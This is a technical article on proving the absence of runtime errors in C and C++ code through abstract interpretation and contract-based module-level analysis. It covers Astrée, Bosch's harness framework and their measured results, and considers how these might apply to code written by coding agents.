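# Sound static analysis of AI-written code before integration: can module-level runtime-error proofs scale?

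## What does a proof of no runtime errors show?

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. Most static analysers look for suspicious patterns. A smaller group can prove that a program will never divide by zero, read past the end of an array or follow an invalid pointer, whatever input it receives. According to the vendor AbsInt's product page, *Fast and sound static analysis*, Airbus has used one such tool, Astrée, on safety-critical aircraft software since 2003, and makers of car steering systems and nuclear control platforms also use it. Whether such proofs would also work for code from language models depends partly on what they cover and how a tool produces them.

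### Runtime errors and undefined behaviour

A runtime error is an operation that fails or has undefined behaviour during execution. In many languages the program then stops with a message, but C and C++ do not guarantee this. The C standard uses the term "undefined behavior" for behaviour, resulting from erroneous code or data, "for which this document imposes no requirements", and C++ has nearly the same wording. The program may crash, compute a wrong number, overwrite unrelated memory, or continue as if nothing had happened. Svoboda's *Examples of Undefined Behavior for Annex J.2 in C23* gives code for each entry in the standard's list. The fragments below show the main classes.

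```c
/* division by zero */
int share(int total, int people) {
    return total / people;         /* undefined if people is 0 */
}

/* array index out of bounds */
int t[10];
for (int i = 0; i <= 10; i++)
    t[i] = i;                      /* undefined when i reaches 10 */

/* invalid pointer */
int *p = NULL;
if (ready) p = &value;
*p = 1;                            /* undefined if ready is 0 */

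/* pointer to a variable that no longer exists */
int *f(void) { int local = 3; return &local; }
int *q = f();
int y = *q;                        /* always undefined */

/* signed integer overflow */
int next(int x) {
    return x + 1;                  /* undefined if x is the largest int */
}

/* shift by too many bits */
unsigned bit(unsigned n) {
    return 1u << n;                /* undefined if n is 32 or more */
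}

/* read of an uninitialised variable */
int sign;
if (n != 0) sign = (n > 0) ? 1 : -1;
return sign < 0;                   /* undefined if n is 0 */

/* data race */
int hits = 0;                      /* two threads share this */
void thread_a(void) { hits++; }
void thread_b(void) { hits++; }    /* undefined if both run at once */
```

ISO WG14, the committee that maintains C, explains in its *Educational Undefined Behavior Technical Report* that C omits checks for errors such as a bad array index because of the work they would add at run time. The program would have to track the size of every array and test every access against it. Compilers instead optimise code on the assumption that the error never happens. Suppose a programmer guards against overflow by writing `if (x + 1 > x)`. Signed overflow is undefined, so the compiler may treat the condition as always true and delete the guard.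 Such bugs often stay hidden in the lightly optimised builds that developers run and debug, then appear in the optimised build that customers get. The effects also vary by machine. *Astrée* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010) reports a test in which one small program with an out-of-range array read ran on four machines. It printed a different value on each of three and crashed on the fourth.

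That makes testing unreliable, since a faulty program can pass its tests by luck. Testing every possible input is also impossible in practice. *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), the manual of an open-source analyser for C, gives the example of a function whose only inputs are two 32-bit integers. If each run took a billionth of a second, trying every pair of inputs would take about 600 years.

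A tool that reasons about the code can cover all those inputs at once. But Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program can decide a non-trivial question about program behaviour automatically and correctly in every case, so every method gives something up. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) sorts the methods by this trade-off. Deductive verification uses logic to prove that code meets written conditions, but it needs some human guidance. Bounded model checking searches executions exhaustively, but only up to a fixed length. Abstract interpretation runs without help and covers every execution, but it sometimes fails to prove that a correct program is correct.

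### Abstract interpretation on a seven-line program

The analyzer executes the program with sets of possible values instead of single values. The simplest useful set is an interval, written [lowest, highest]. The loop below comes from Miné's tutorial, with two divisions added at the end.

```c
1  int a = 0, b = 0;
2  while (a < 100) {
3      a = a + 1;
4      b = b + 1;
5  }
6  int x = 1000 / a;
7  int y = 1000 / b;
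```

Before the loop, both variables have the interval [0, 0]. The analysis replaces each instruction with an operation on intervals. Adding 1 raises both ends by 1, and passing the test `a < 100` caps the interval for `a` at 99. After one pass through the loop body, the interval for `a` is therefore [1, 1].

Execution now returns to line 2, where two paths meet: one from the start of the program, with `a` in [0, 0], and one from the end of the loop body, with `a` in [1, 1]. The analyser has to cover both, so it takes the smallest interval that contains the two. This operation is the join, and the rule, which Miné gives in *Abstract Interpretation II*, a set of course slides, is

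[l₁, u₁] ⊔ [l₂, u₂] = [min(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)].

Here it yields [0, 1]. The analyser goes round again with that interval, and then again with the next:

| Visit to line 2 | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| … | … | … |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 101] |
| 103 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] |

From visit 101 onwards the interval for `a` stays the same. One round of the loop acts on it as the function

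F(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ∩ [−∞, 99]) + 1),

and F([0, 100]) = [0, 100]. An interval that F maps to itself is a fixpoint. It covers every real execution, by induction: the starting value 0 lies in it, and one more iteration from any value in it leads to another value in it.

A hundred rounds is slow for such a small loop, and for `b` the rounds would never end, because no test bounds it. Widening solves both problems by extrapolating. *An Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2003) sets out the standard form, which replaces any bound that has moved since the last round with infinity. The interval for `a` goes from [0, 0] to [0, 1] in the first round, so widening turns it into [0, +∞]. Applying F to that gives [0, 100], which lies inside [0, +∞], so the computation can stop. The widened interval is too large, but one further pass without widening brings it back to [0, 100]. For `b` the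 result is [0, +∞], and the extra pass changes nothing.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003), which introduced much of Astrée's design, describes a more gradual form of widening. A moving bound steps through a list of chosen thresholds before it goes to infinity. If the list contains 100 and nothing between 0 and 100, the first widening of `a` gives [0, 100].

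The program reaches the division on line 6 only when the test has failed, so `a` is at least 100 and its range narrows from [0, 100] to [100, 100]. This range excludes zero, so the analyser gives no warning about line 6. The absence of a warning proves that no possible run divides by zero there.

In every real run, `b` is also 100 at that point, because the two counters change together. But the analyser stores a separate interval for each counter and does not record how they are related. Its interval for `b` is [0, +∞], which contains zero, so it raises a false alarm on line 7. More rounds would not help, because the table shows that the lower bound of `b` stays at 0 however many are run. With 32-bit integers, the missing relation also causes a false overflow alarm on line 4.

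Octagons, which Astrée offers, are a richer kind of set that solves this problem. They record constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c between pairs of variables, including the fact that `a` − `b` is 0, so the analyser can prove line 7 safe as well as line 6. Blanchet and colleagues report that octagons take time cubic in the number of variables and memory quadratic in it. That is too much for thousands of variables at once, so Astrée tracks octagons only within small groups. Octagons also do not help when a program stores the answer to "is X zero?" in a flag and later divides by X only if the flag is false. To prove that division safe, the analyser must link a yes-or-no variable to a number, and Blanchet and colleagues built another domain for this, based on decision trees. Other false alarms arise even when no relation between variables has been lost. In Miné's example, the program has just checked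 that a variable between −10 and 10 is not zero, but an interval cannot leave out a value in the middle of its range.

### Alarms

An analysis is sound if it misses no error of the classes it covers, under its stated assumptions. In Miné's notation, let P be the set of states the program can reach, A the set the analyser computes, and S the set of safe states. Soundness means that P lies inside A. If A lies inside S, then so does P, and the proof is complete. If A contains states outside S, the analyser reports an alarm, and the analysis has not settled whether the program can reach an unsafe state.

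A true alarm marks an error that could really occur, while a false alarm results only from the analyser's imprecision or from context it lacked. The analyser cannot distinguish the two, but it can determine whether all the values it has computed lead to the error or only some of them. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund, 2023), a case study from Bosch, calls the alarm definite in the first case and possible in the second. Dereferencing a pointer that has just been set to null gives a definite alarm, and line 7 above gives a possible one. A definite alarm can still be false, because the paper notes that definite alarms can also disappear once the analyser has tighter limits on a function's inputs.

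After a possible alarm, the analyser discards the values that cause the error and continues with the rest. After a definite alarm, no values remain, so it stops following that path and leaves the code after it unchecked until someone fixes the error. (When an error has a predictable outcome, such as an integer that wraps round, Astrée follows that outcome as well.) The analyser's findings about code after an alarm therefore hold only if that alarm is false. As Bühler and colleagues put it, "Each alarm, in general, is also an assumption". If a report has ten unexamined alarms and one is true, later lines may contain errors that the analyser did not report.

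Libraries and other reusable modules produce another kind of alarm, the justified alarm. It marks an error that a permitted use of the module could trigger, even if no current caller does. In an example from Bosch, a function returns entry `i` of a ten-element array without checking `i`. Every caller in the current product may pass a valid index, but a future caller could pass an invalid one.

### Sound analysers, bug finders and tests

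Four tools, all based on abstract interpretation, appear often in work on sound analysis of C. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues name three commercial ones, Astrée, Polyspace Code Prover and TrustInSoft Analyzer. The fourth is Eva, part of the open-source Frama-C framework. According to AbsInt, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2020 that Astrée was one of only two tools that met its criteria for sound analysis.

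Most analysers on the market are bug finders. Kästner and colleagues, who include Astrée's developers and so have a stake in the comparison, listed Coverity, Klocwork and Splint among the examples at the time. A bug finder may skip code that is hard to analyse, ignore some kinds of error, or use a simplified model of the language. This keeps the number of alarms down and makes the tool useful on almost any code, but many errors of the kind it looks for may remain even when it reports nothing. A crash in a test is always a real error, but a passing test covers only the input it ran on.

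Sound tools handle a narrower range of programs in exchange for their guarantee. In 2010, Astrée did not support dynamic memory allocation or unbounded recursion. AbsInt still warns that heavy use of C++'s high-level features and template library can lead to unsatisfactory results and analysis times. Eva works best on embedded or similar code without multithreading, and its analysis is often imprecise for linked lists.

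### What the proof leaves out

A sound analyser needs no specification to prove that a program has no runtime errors. The rule that a divisor must not be zero follows from the language, so Blanchet and colleagues could extract every condition from the source code automatically. The proof's largest gap is that, without a specification, it can't show that the program does what it is meant to do. A braking function that always returns zero has no runtime errors. The proof also doesn't show that a program ever finishes. Bühler and colleagues give a loop that starts with `y` at 50 and repeatedly adds half the distance to 100. Integer division rounds down, so `y` stays at 99 and the loop runs forever without performing an undefined operation.

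A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. Kästner and colleagues describe a program that reads the position of a switch from hardware. Astrée raises an alarm because the value could be anything. The engineer knows that the switch has eight positions and declares the range 0 to 7, which removes the alarm. If a later version of the hardware delivers some other value, the proof no longer applies, and the analyser's output will not show this. The same is true if the analysis uses the wrong integer size for the target processor or an incorrect description of a library function whose code the analyser does not have.

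A wrong assumption about where the program starts can be worse, since the analyser may skip whole functions. Bühler and colleagues describe an application in which one function sets a flag, `ok1`, and a second does its work only if the flag is set. If the analyser takes the second function as the start of a complete program, the flag still has its initial value of 0. The analyser then treats the work as unreachable and misses any error in it. An option to treat global variables as unknown prevents this, but the user has to remember to switch it on.

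Tools also differ in which errors they check for. Eva does not check C's strict aliasing rules, which limit the types of pointer through which a program may access a piece of memory, and it cannot take interrupts into account. By default, it raises no alarm when an unsigned integer overflows, because C defines the result as wrapping around, even though the programmer may not have intended that. A proof of no runtime errors therefore covers only the kinds of error the tool checks for, on the target and inputs assumed in the analysis.

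### Early or late

What the analyser can prove also depends on how much of the system it analyses. If it analyses the function `share` from the first listing alone, it must assume that the number of people could be anything, including zero, so it raises an alarm at the division. If every caller in the finished product passes at least 1, an analysis of the whole product would raise no alarm there.

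Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates in the car industry. Module-level analysis can start as soon as a module exists, but it covers the module without the surrounding code. The missing context leads to many false alarms unless contracts (checkable statements of what a function requires and guarantees) supply it. Integration analysis covers the assembled system, so it has the context, but it comes when errors are expensive to fix. On large systems it can also be so slow that engineers lower the precision, which causes more false alarms. In either setting, false alarms take a lot of work to clear. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that clearing them by hand would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand lines with a false alarm rate of 5%.

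None of these works measured code from a language model, so any conclusion about such code is extrapolation. A proof about a C function is valid regardless of who wrote the function, but removing false alarms may take more work when the code comes from a language model. Much of the code that Blanchet and colleagues analysed came from a generator that turned engineers' diagrams into C in the same few patterns every time, so one improvement to the analyser could remove dozens or hundreds of false alarms. A coding agent, meaning a language model that edits files and runs tools to complete a programming task, does not write code in such regular patterns.

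The Bosch paper favours early analysis partly because developers get the alarms while they still know the code. With an agent there may be no such developer. If the analysis waits until integration, someone has to judge alarms in code that no person has ever known well and that other modules already depend on. If it runs on each module as the agent finishes it, the agent can act on the alarms at once, but each module brings its own false alarms, and these add up when a fast agent produces many modules.

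## How can a module be proved before the rest of the system exists?

To analyse a program, Astrée needs a function to start from, initial values for the variables and a body for every function the program calls. A module on its own lacks some or all of these. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues' framework automatically generates the missing pieces as a verification harness, extra code that surrounds the module and makes it a complete program. The harness lets each missing part of the system do anything its interface permits, so a proof for the module should hold whatever the other modules turn out to do. Bosch keeps the tool in-house, so outsiders have to judge it by the paper's pseudocode and examples.

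### Building the harness

The framework first works out the module's interface, which consists of the types, functions and global variables that the module provides and those it needs from elsewhere. For each function that the module calls but does not contain, the framework writes a stub, a stand-in that may return any value of the function's return type. It then writes a driver, a `main` function that calls the module. The driver below, adapted from an example in the paper, is for a module with an initialisation function, two other public functions and one global variable. It uses `any_value` in place of Astrée's longer directive, which gives a variable its full range ([0, 255] for an `unsigned char`).

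```c
int mode;                            /* global variable */

int main(void) {
    any_value(mode);
    start();                         /* initialisation */
    while (1) {
        unsigned char choice;
        any_value(choice);
        switch (choice) {
        case 0: step(); break;
        case 1: { int k; any_value(k); scale(k); break; }
        }
    }
}
```

Embedded controllers usually run this way, initialising once and then repeating the same tasks until they are switched off. Because `choice` can have any value on each pass, the driver covers every order of calls to `step` and `scale`, with every possible argument for `scale`. The analyser treats this loop like any other, and its fixpoint covers call sequences of any length.

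The driver assigns `mode` only once, before the loop, although other modules may write to it between two calls. One assignment is enough if `start` does not write to `mode`, because the analyser always includes the state from before the loop in the join at the top of the loop. With intervals, `mode` therefore has its full range on every pass. Polyspace, another commercial analyser, builds its driver in the same way. According to MathWorks' *Variables to initialize (-main-generator-writes-variables)*, the aim is that each function is analysed with every possible value, since nobody knows which function ran before it.

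If `start` sets `mode` to 1 and neither `step` nor `scale` changes it, the analyser treats `mode` as 1 throughout the loop and accepts a division by `mode` in `step`. If another module later sets `mode` to 0, the finished system divides by zero, an error that the module's analysis missed. The driver printed in the Bosch paper has this gap, which the paper does not discuss, though the real tool may well close it. One remedy is to give shared variables their full range again on every pass through the loop. Polyspace does this for the inputs of code generated from Simulink, a tool for designing software as diagrams. MathWorks' *How Polyspace Analysis of Generated Code Works* shows the assignment inside the loop, and under *Inputs (-variables-written-in-loop)* each such variable may have any value that its type allows.

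Assuming the full range for every unknown value makes the analysis crude but convenient. Cousot and Cousot call this worst-case separate analysis in *Modular Static Program Analysis*. Engineers can analyse all modules in parallel, and when one module changes, they need to reanalyse only that module. Both properties would suit agents that produce many modules at once. But Cousot and Cousot note that the method is often too imprecise, which is why the Bosch framework adds contracts.

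### How one contract serves two analyses

The paper's main example is a square-root function with a precondition and a postcondition:

```c
/// [[ requires: x >= 0.0 ]]
/// [[ ensures: return >= 0.0 ]]
float sqrt(float x);
```

The framework puts this contract into the stub when it analyses a module that calls `sqrt`, and into the driver when it analyses the module that implements `sqrt`. In the code below, `check` raises an alarm if its condition might fail, and `assume` discards all values that violate its condition.

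```c
/* stub, for analysing a caller */
float sqrt(float x) {
    float result;
    check(x >= 0.0f);
    any_value(result);
    assume(result >= 0.0f);
    return result;
}

/* part of the driver, for analysing sqrt itself */
case 0: {
    float arg;
    any_value(arg);
    assume(arg >= 0.0f);
    float r = sqrt(arg);
    check(r >= 0.0f);
    break;
}
```

Suppose a caller computes `1.0f / (sqrt(d) + 1.0f)`. With a plain stub, `sqrt(d)` could be −1, so Astrée reports a possible division by zero. With the contract, the result is at least 0 and the divisor at least 1, so the alarm disappears. The contract also requires the caller's analysis to show that `d` is never negative. If it cannot, the alarm appears at the call, close to the code that computed `d`. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues count this as a benefit, because without the contract the alarm would appear inside the called function,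 where it is harder to judge.

This division of labour is older than the Bosch framework. *Clousot* (Fähndrich and Logozzo, 2010) describes a Microsoft checker for C# and related languages that analyses every method in isolation. It assumes the method's own precondition and checks its postcondition. At each call to another method, it checks that method's precondition and assumes its postcondition. Current tools for C also separate the two roles. *Function Contracts*, the documentation for the bounded model checker ESBMC, describes one mode that checks a function's body against its contract and another that replaces calls to the function with the contract. A function with no written precondition gets the condition "true", which allows any input.

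The Bosch framework has five types of contract. The table lists where each one acts as an assumption and where the framework checks it.

| Contract | Example | Assumed | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `x` is at least 0 | in the driver | in the stub, at each call |
| Postcondition | the result is at least 0 | in the stub | in the driver, after the call |
| Array specification | a pointer leads to at least `n` bytes | in the driver | in the stub, at each call |
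| Invariant | a cylinder counter never exceeds the number of cylinders | when the driver initialises the variable | at each write to the variable |
| Call sequence | a function runs once at the start, or repeatedly afterwards | in the order of calls in the driver | the paper describes no check |

Array specifications are necessary because a C pointer does not carry the length of the array behind it. The standard function `memcmp` compares the first `n` bytes of two blocks of memory, so its contract requires both blocks to have at least `n` bytes. The stub tests this by reading byte `n - 1` of each block. If a block is too short, Astrée raises its ordinary alarm for an invalid pointer. (In one case the printed stub is stricter than the contract. When `n` is 0, the unsigned subtraction wraps round to a huge index, and a permitted call causes a false alarm.)

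Call sequences have only two labels, `init` for functions the driver calls before the loop and `cyclic` for functions it calls inside the loop. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues found that this distinction prevents many false alarms, since cyclic functions often depend on variables that an initialisation function has set. Two labels can't express a rule such as "open the file before reading it" or "release each buffer once". *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents ACCORD, which builds a richer description for C libraries. Its "interface protocol" covers the permitted calls, their possible outcomes and the resources that pass from one call to the next. But ACCORD relies on deductive verification in the proof assistant Rocq, which is much more demanding than running a static analyser. The two labels suit a braking controller well, but an agent writing a file-handling library would probably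 need a richer description.

### Inferring contracts

Large existing code bases rarely have contracts, and Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues consider it infeasible to add them all by hand. They therefore obtain contracts automatically from two sources. The simpler source is the interface file that a car project may already have. AUTOSAR, an industry standard for such files, lets a designer declare, for example, that a value lies between 0 and 32,000, and their framework turns this into a precondition, a postcondition or an array specification. The framework also takes invariants from ASAM MDX, a similar standard for messages between modules.

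The other source is Astrée itself. In the paper's example, one module divides by the result of a function in another:

```c
float bar(float x) { return max(x, 1.0f); }     /* module B */
float foo(float x) { return 1.0f / bar(x); }    /* module A */
```

Suppose the framework analyses module A first. It has no contract for `bar`, so the stub can return anything, and Astrée reports a possible division by zero in `foo`. The analysis of module B then shows that `bar` never returns less than 1, whatever its input. The framework stores this as the contract `ensures: return >= 1.0`. In the second round it puts the contract into the stub, and the alarm in `foo` disappears. The second round also narrows the result of `foo` to between 0 and 1, which may help a module that calls `foo`. A third round changes nothing, so the process stops. If the framework had started with module B, the first round would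 have cleared the alarm.

Global variables are harder, because several functions in several modules may write to the same one. Let M be the set of modules, and Fₘ the set of functions in module m. Let Rₘ(f, v) be the values that variable v may have after function f of module m has run. If f does not change v, then Rₘ(f, v) is ⊥, the empty set of values. The framework joins the values over all functions of a module, and then over all modules:

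Valueₘ(v) = ⊔ { Rₘ(f, v) : f ∈ Fₘ }

Value(v) = ⊔ { Valueₘ(v) : m ∈ M }

For example, suppose module A has one function that leaves `speed` in [0, 50] and another that leaves it in [20, 80], while module B has a function that sets it to 200. The join is [0, 80] for module A and [200, 200] for module B, so Value(speed) is [0, 200] and the inferred invariant is `speed >= 0 && speed <= 200`. This invariant also admits the values from 81 to 199, which no function writes. If Astrée has a short list of values instead of an interval, the framework can keep the list, as in `x == 0 || x == 10`.

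The framework does the same for return values and function arguments. For arguments, it records what each module passes to its stubs, joins the results over all callers, and uses them as preconditions when it next analyses the function.

The complete algorithm is short:

1. Start with the contracts that people or interface files supply, and no inferred ones. Give every variable without a contract its full range.
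2. Build a harness for a module from all current contracts, and run Astrée on it.
3. Update the joins and the inferred contracts, and go on to the next module.
4. After the last module, start another round, unless the last round changed no contract.

If something has both a supplied contract and an inferred one, the framework keeps the supplied one. The number of rounds depends on how many modules affect one another and on the order of analysis.

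In the previous section's loop analysis, the intervals started small and grew, and they covered every execution only at a fixpoint. Inferred contracts instead start at the full range and shrink. Cousot and Cousot describe this shrinking iteration in general terms and show that its result is sound after every round, so an engineer who runs out of time can stop early and use the current result.

The module-level iteration is less precise than an analysis of the whole program. Suppose one module contains only `a = b`, another contains only `b = a`, and both variables start at 0. They stay at 0 forever, and an analysis that starts from 0 would find this. The module-level iteration instead starts with both variables at full range. Each module then copies the full range from the other, and no round narrows it.

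Shrinking can also be very slow. If one module sets `y` to `x - 1` whenever `x` is positive and to 0 otherwise, and another module copies `y` back to `x`, the upper bound of `x` falls by 1 in each round. With 32-bit integers, reaching a fixpoint could take about two billion rounds. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues state that their process eventually reaches one because contracts can only become narrower. Cousot and Cousot say that an analyser may need a further operation, narrowing, to force the iteration to end.

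### Why the separate proofs combine

This arrangement looks circular because the proof for a caller relies on what `sqrt` returns, and the proof for `sqrt` relies on what its callers pass. The Bosch paper does not explain why this is valid, but the usual argument is short.

If every module's analysis finishes without an alarm, the assembled system cannot have a runtime error or break a contract. If it did, there would be a first such failure, and some module's code would be running when it happened. Every contract had held until then, so that module had received only inputs and return values that its harness covers, and its analysis, being sound, would have raised an alarm. The argument also applies when two modules rely on each other's contracts, because one of them would have to break a contract first, and its own analysis would have reported that.

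The argument also holds for code written by a language model, although Bosch tried the framework only on production car software. The argument fails if any of three conditions is not met.

Every assumed contract must also be checked. Cousot and Cousot formally require the analysis of each part to establish whatever the other parts assume about it. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues describe this check for preconditions, postconditions, array specifications and invariants, but for call sequences they describe only the assumption. If the finished system calls a `cyclic` function before initialisation, no module's analysis would report it, so someone has to verify the order separately. Their framework also makes some assumptions from types alone, such as that an enumeration variable holds one of its named values. C does not enforce this, so strictly that assumption needs a check too.

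Other tools leave more to the user. Eva can use a function's contract in place of its body, which saves time on complex functions. Frama-C's *Eva manual* warns that Eva does not then try to check the body against the contract, so if the contract is wrong, an error in the caller may go unreported. When a library is too large or complex for its contract to be proved, *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) generates contracts strong enough to prove the calling program correct, then tests the library against them. This is weaker than a full proof, because the tests can miss an input that breaks the contract. Some of these contracts hold only for the program that calls the library, which makes them simpler to find but no use to other callers. The Bosch framework's inferred preconditions have the same limitation, because they describe the existing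 callers.

**The analysis must count every write to a variable.** According to the paper, the framework joins the results when a variable has several writers, so the set M must contain all of them, including any interrupt handler, assembly code or library without source code that writes to a global variable. The formula also leaves out the value that a variable has before any function writes to it. Global integers in C start at 0 by default. If every function writes a value of at least 1, the inferred contract excludes 0, yet a function that runs early enough could still read it.

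Stubs can also hide writes. Suppose a module sets `count` to 1, calls the missing function `read_sensor(&count)` and then divides by `count`. The plain stub in the paper changes only its return value, so `count` would stay at 1 and the division would look safe, even though the real function may store a 0 there. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues allow postconditions to describe such side effects, but a person or tool has to supply them. Clousot relies on guesses about which memory a call changes, and Fähndrich and Logozzo acknowledge that these guesses can be too optimistic when two names refer to the same memory. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, is stricter. According to CPROVER's *Assigns Clauses*, each function contract lists the memory that the function may write, and the list is empty by default. When CBMC replaces a call with the contract, it lets everything on the list take any value.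 This is sound only if a separate check shows that the function writes nowhere else.

The same concern applies to harnesses that a language model writes, which TrustInSoft (2026) has announced as a feature of its analyser. Bosch's rule ensures that a stub can return every permitted value, but a stub written by a language model could omit a value that causes an error.

**Until a module has results, the analysis must assume that it can write any value to a shared variable.** Suppose two finished modules write values between 1 and 50 to a variable, and a third, still unwritten, will write 0. A join over the available results gives [1, 50], which leaves out the third module, so the analysis misses a possible division by zero. Cousot and Cousot avoid this by starting every missing part at full range, meaning any possible value, and refining it when the part becomes available. In the Bosch paper,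 a variable without any contract has its full range, but the paper does not cover the case where some modules that write to the variable have results and others do not exist yet.

When the third module is added, its analysis checks the inferred invariant at each write and raises an alarm at the 0. Until then, the earlier proof is only provisional, as it is when someone edits a module after the framework has inferred contracts from it.

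Missing results from neighbouring modules could be a bigger problem for coding agents than for Bosch. If agents write twenty modules in parallel, most of a module's neighbours have no results when it is first analysed. The framework can then either assume full ranges for the neighbours' variables, which raises many false alarms, or use provisional contracts and repeat the analyses later. Ranges that a designer fixes before coding starts, as in an AUTOSAR file, would avoid many of these false alarms and repeated analyses. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Bosch did not test such a case.

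### What the contracts cannot express

Bosch kept the contract language simple so that Astrée could check contracts with little extra work. The contracts are meant to rule out runtime errors, not to prove that a function behaves as intended.

Even for some runtime errors, the language is too weak. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues give an example from a braking system, in which the code subtracts neighbouring elements of an array and divides by the difference. The paper does not print the code, but interpolation in a table of measurements typically looks like this:

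```c
float slope(const float x[], const float y[], int i) {
    return (y[i+1] - y[i]) / (x[i+1] - x[i]);
}
```

If two neighbouring elements of `x` are equal, the function divides by zero. The Bosch team observed that neighbouring elements always differed, but they could not write this in a contract, although they could give the length of the array and the range of a variable. If every element lies in [0, 100], the difference lies in [−100, 100], which contains zero, so the false alarm remains. Alarms of this class did not occur when Bosch analysed the whole braking system.

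A more expressive contract language would solve only half of the problem, because the analyser must also be able to handle the conditions written in it. Clousot accepts conditions on all elements of an array, and Fähndrich and Logozzo show how it handles a stack whose stored elements must never be null. Its developers built special sets for simple facts of this kind but deliberately left out more complex ones. A contract that compares neighbouring elements would help only if the analyser could store the comparison and use it at the division.

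Inference can lose a relation that the analyser has already found. In an example from Frama-C, `x` and `y` are each either 0 or 1 but are never equal, and the program divides 10 by `x - y`. With suitable settings, Eva follows the two cases separately and proves the division safe. But its summary lists the values of each variable on its own, as {0, 1} for both. If a framework turned this summary into contracts, the analyser would have to allow for `x` and `y` being equal in another module that divided by `x - y`, and it would raise a false alarm. Value(v) has the same weakness, because it joins the values of one variable at a time.

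When no contract can express the missing fact, a developer can sometimes check it in the code. If the elements of `x` always increase, `slope` can store the difference in a variable and divide only when that variable is positive. An interval analysis can use this test, so the alarm disappears. The product then contains a test that always succeeds, and the developer has to decide what `slope` should return if it ever fails.

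## What does early analysis cost compared with late analysis?

Bosch has measured both on the same code. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues took three car subsystems that were still in development and analysed each one as a whole and module by module, with the same Astrée settings throughout. The driver assistance system has 17,000 lines of C, the braking system 6,000 lines of C++ and the cruise control 7,000 lines of C++. The comparison has four stages:

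1. Integration analysis uses no stubs or contracts, because all the code is present.
2. Module-level analysis runs each module in its harness, with only the assumptions that follow from types, such as that a floating-point variable holds a valid number.
3. The framework adds inferred contracts. It takes them from earlier Astrée results for all three systems, and also from interface files for braking.
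4. Experts add contracts by hand.

The framework inferred 28 contracts for driver assistance, 147 for braking and 127 for cruise control. Experts wrote 6 for driver assistance and 13 for cruise control, and saw no need for any in the braking system. The table gives the number of alarms at each stage and, in brackets, the share of the code that the analysis reached.

| Analysis | Driver assistance | Braking | Cruise control |
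|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 131 (83.7%) | 21 (64.8%) | 190 (75.8%) |
| Modules, types only | 131 (90.4%) | 92 (93.8%) | 304 (99.8%) |
| Modules, inferred contracts | 108 (89.4%) | 12 (99.3%) | 301 (99.8%) |
| Modules, inferred and manual contracts | 102 (89.4%) | not needed | 173 (99.8%) |

### Why the alarms rise and then fall

In the braking system, alarms rose from 21 to 92 when Astrée had no access to the surrounding modules, and fell to 12 when contracts replaced the missing context. Of the 92 alarms, 61 concerned overflows and values outside a valid range, and the inferred contracts removed all but 8 of these. Inference clears such alarms most easily because knowing a value's range is often enough to rule them out.

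The modules ended with 12 alarms and the integrated system with 21, even though Astrée had all the code at integration. One likely reason is that contracts also limit the values that enter the system from outside, and the integration stage had no contracts. With the same input ranges, integration analysis might have raised fewer than 21 alarms too, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of module-level analysis. The paper puts the reduction at about 50%, but a fall from 21 to 12 is 43%.

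For driver assistance, Astrée reported 131 alarms in total, both on the whole system and on single modules. Most of these alarms are unrelated to context. They come from compiler-specific functions that Astrée does not recognize and from endless loops that are meant to wait for a reset. Without these two classes, the count rose from 49 on the whole system to 55 on single modules, then fell to 32 with inferred contracts and 26 with the six manual ones.

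Inference did little for cruise control, where the 127 inferred contracts removed only 3 of the 304 alarms. The 13 manual contracts then removed 128, or about ten each. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues attribute this to complex dependencies between the modules. The manual contracts cut alarms about uninitialised variables from 61 to 12, pointer and array alarms from 22 to 3, and alarms specific to C++ from 19 to none, but overflow and range alarms only from 166 to 139. Inference mainly supplies ranges, and many of the missing facts were probably of another kind, such as which function must run first to initialise an object. The paper does not print the 13 contracts, so this is a guess.

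Even with every contract in place, the analysis raised about 2 alarms per thousand lines in braking, 6 in driver assistance and 25 in cruise control. These rates vary so widely that their average would poorly predict the rate for a fourth system.

Module-level analysis also reached more code than integration analysis, for two reasons. First, the harness calls every public function, including those the integrated product never uses. Second, Astrée stops following a path after a definite alarm, so one such alarm near the start of an integrated program can keep it from reaching a lot of code. The harness limits this effect by entering each function separately. Only the first reason can apply to the braking system, where integration analysis left 35% of the code unreached without raising any definite alarms.

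The Bosch team compared the alarms by hand and found that analyzing the modules with contracts missed none of the relevant alarms from the integrated system. It also raised alarms in code that integration analysis had not reached. The paper does not state how many of the remaining 12, 102 and 173 alarms were true, and outsiders can't repeat the count because Bosch cannot share the subsystems. The three systems together have only 30,000 lines.

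### Running time

| | Driver assistance (C) | Braking (C++) | Cruise control (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of modules | 18 | 45 | 13 |
| Median time per module | 4 s | 20 s | 48 s |
| Slowest module | 89 s | 32 s | 789 s |
| All modules, times added | 241 s | 950 s | 1,510 s |
| Integration analysis | 710 s | 41 s | 157 s |

For the C system, analysing every module took about a third of the time of integration analysis. For the C++ systems, it took about 23 times as long for braking and 10 times as long for cruise control. Module-level analysis was slower for C++ mainly because of preprocessing, the step in which Astrée reads the header files that a source file includes. Integration analysis does this once, while module-level analysis repeats it for each module. The braking modules average about 130 lines, so reading headers probably takes up most of their 20 seconds.

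One cruise control module took 789 seconds to analyse in its harness, five times as long as the whole integrated system. The module contains nested loops, and Astrée was set to unroll loops, which means analysing each iteration separately to gain precision. Astrée had to analyse these loops more often in the harness, where the inputs could be almost anything, than in the integrated system, where the inputs are more specific.

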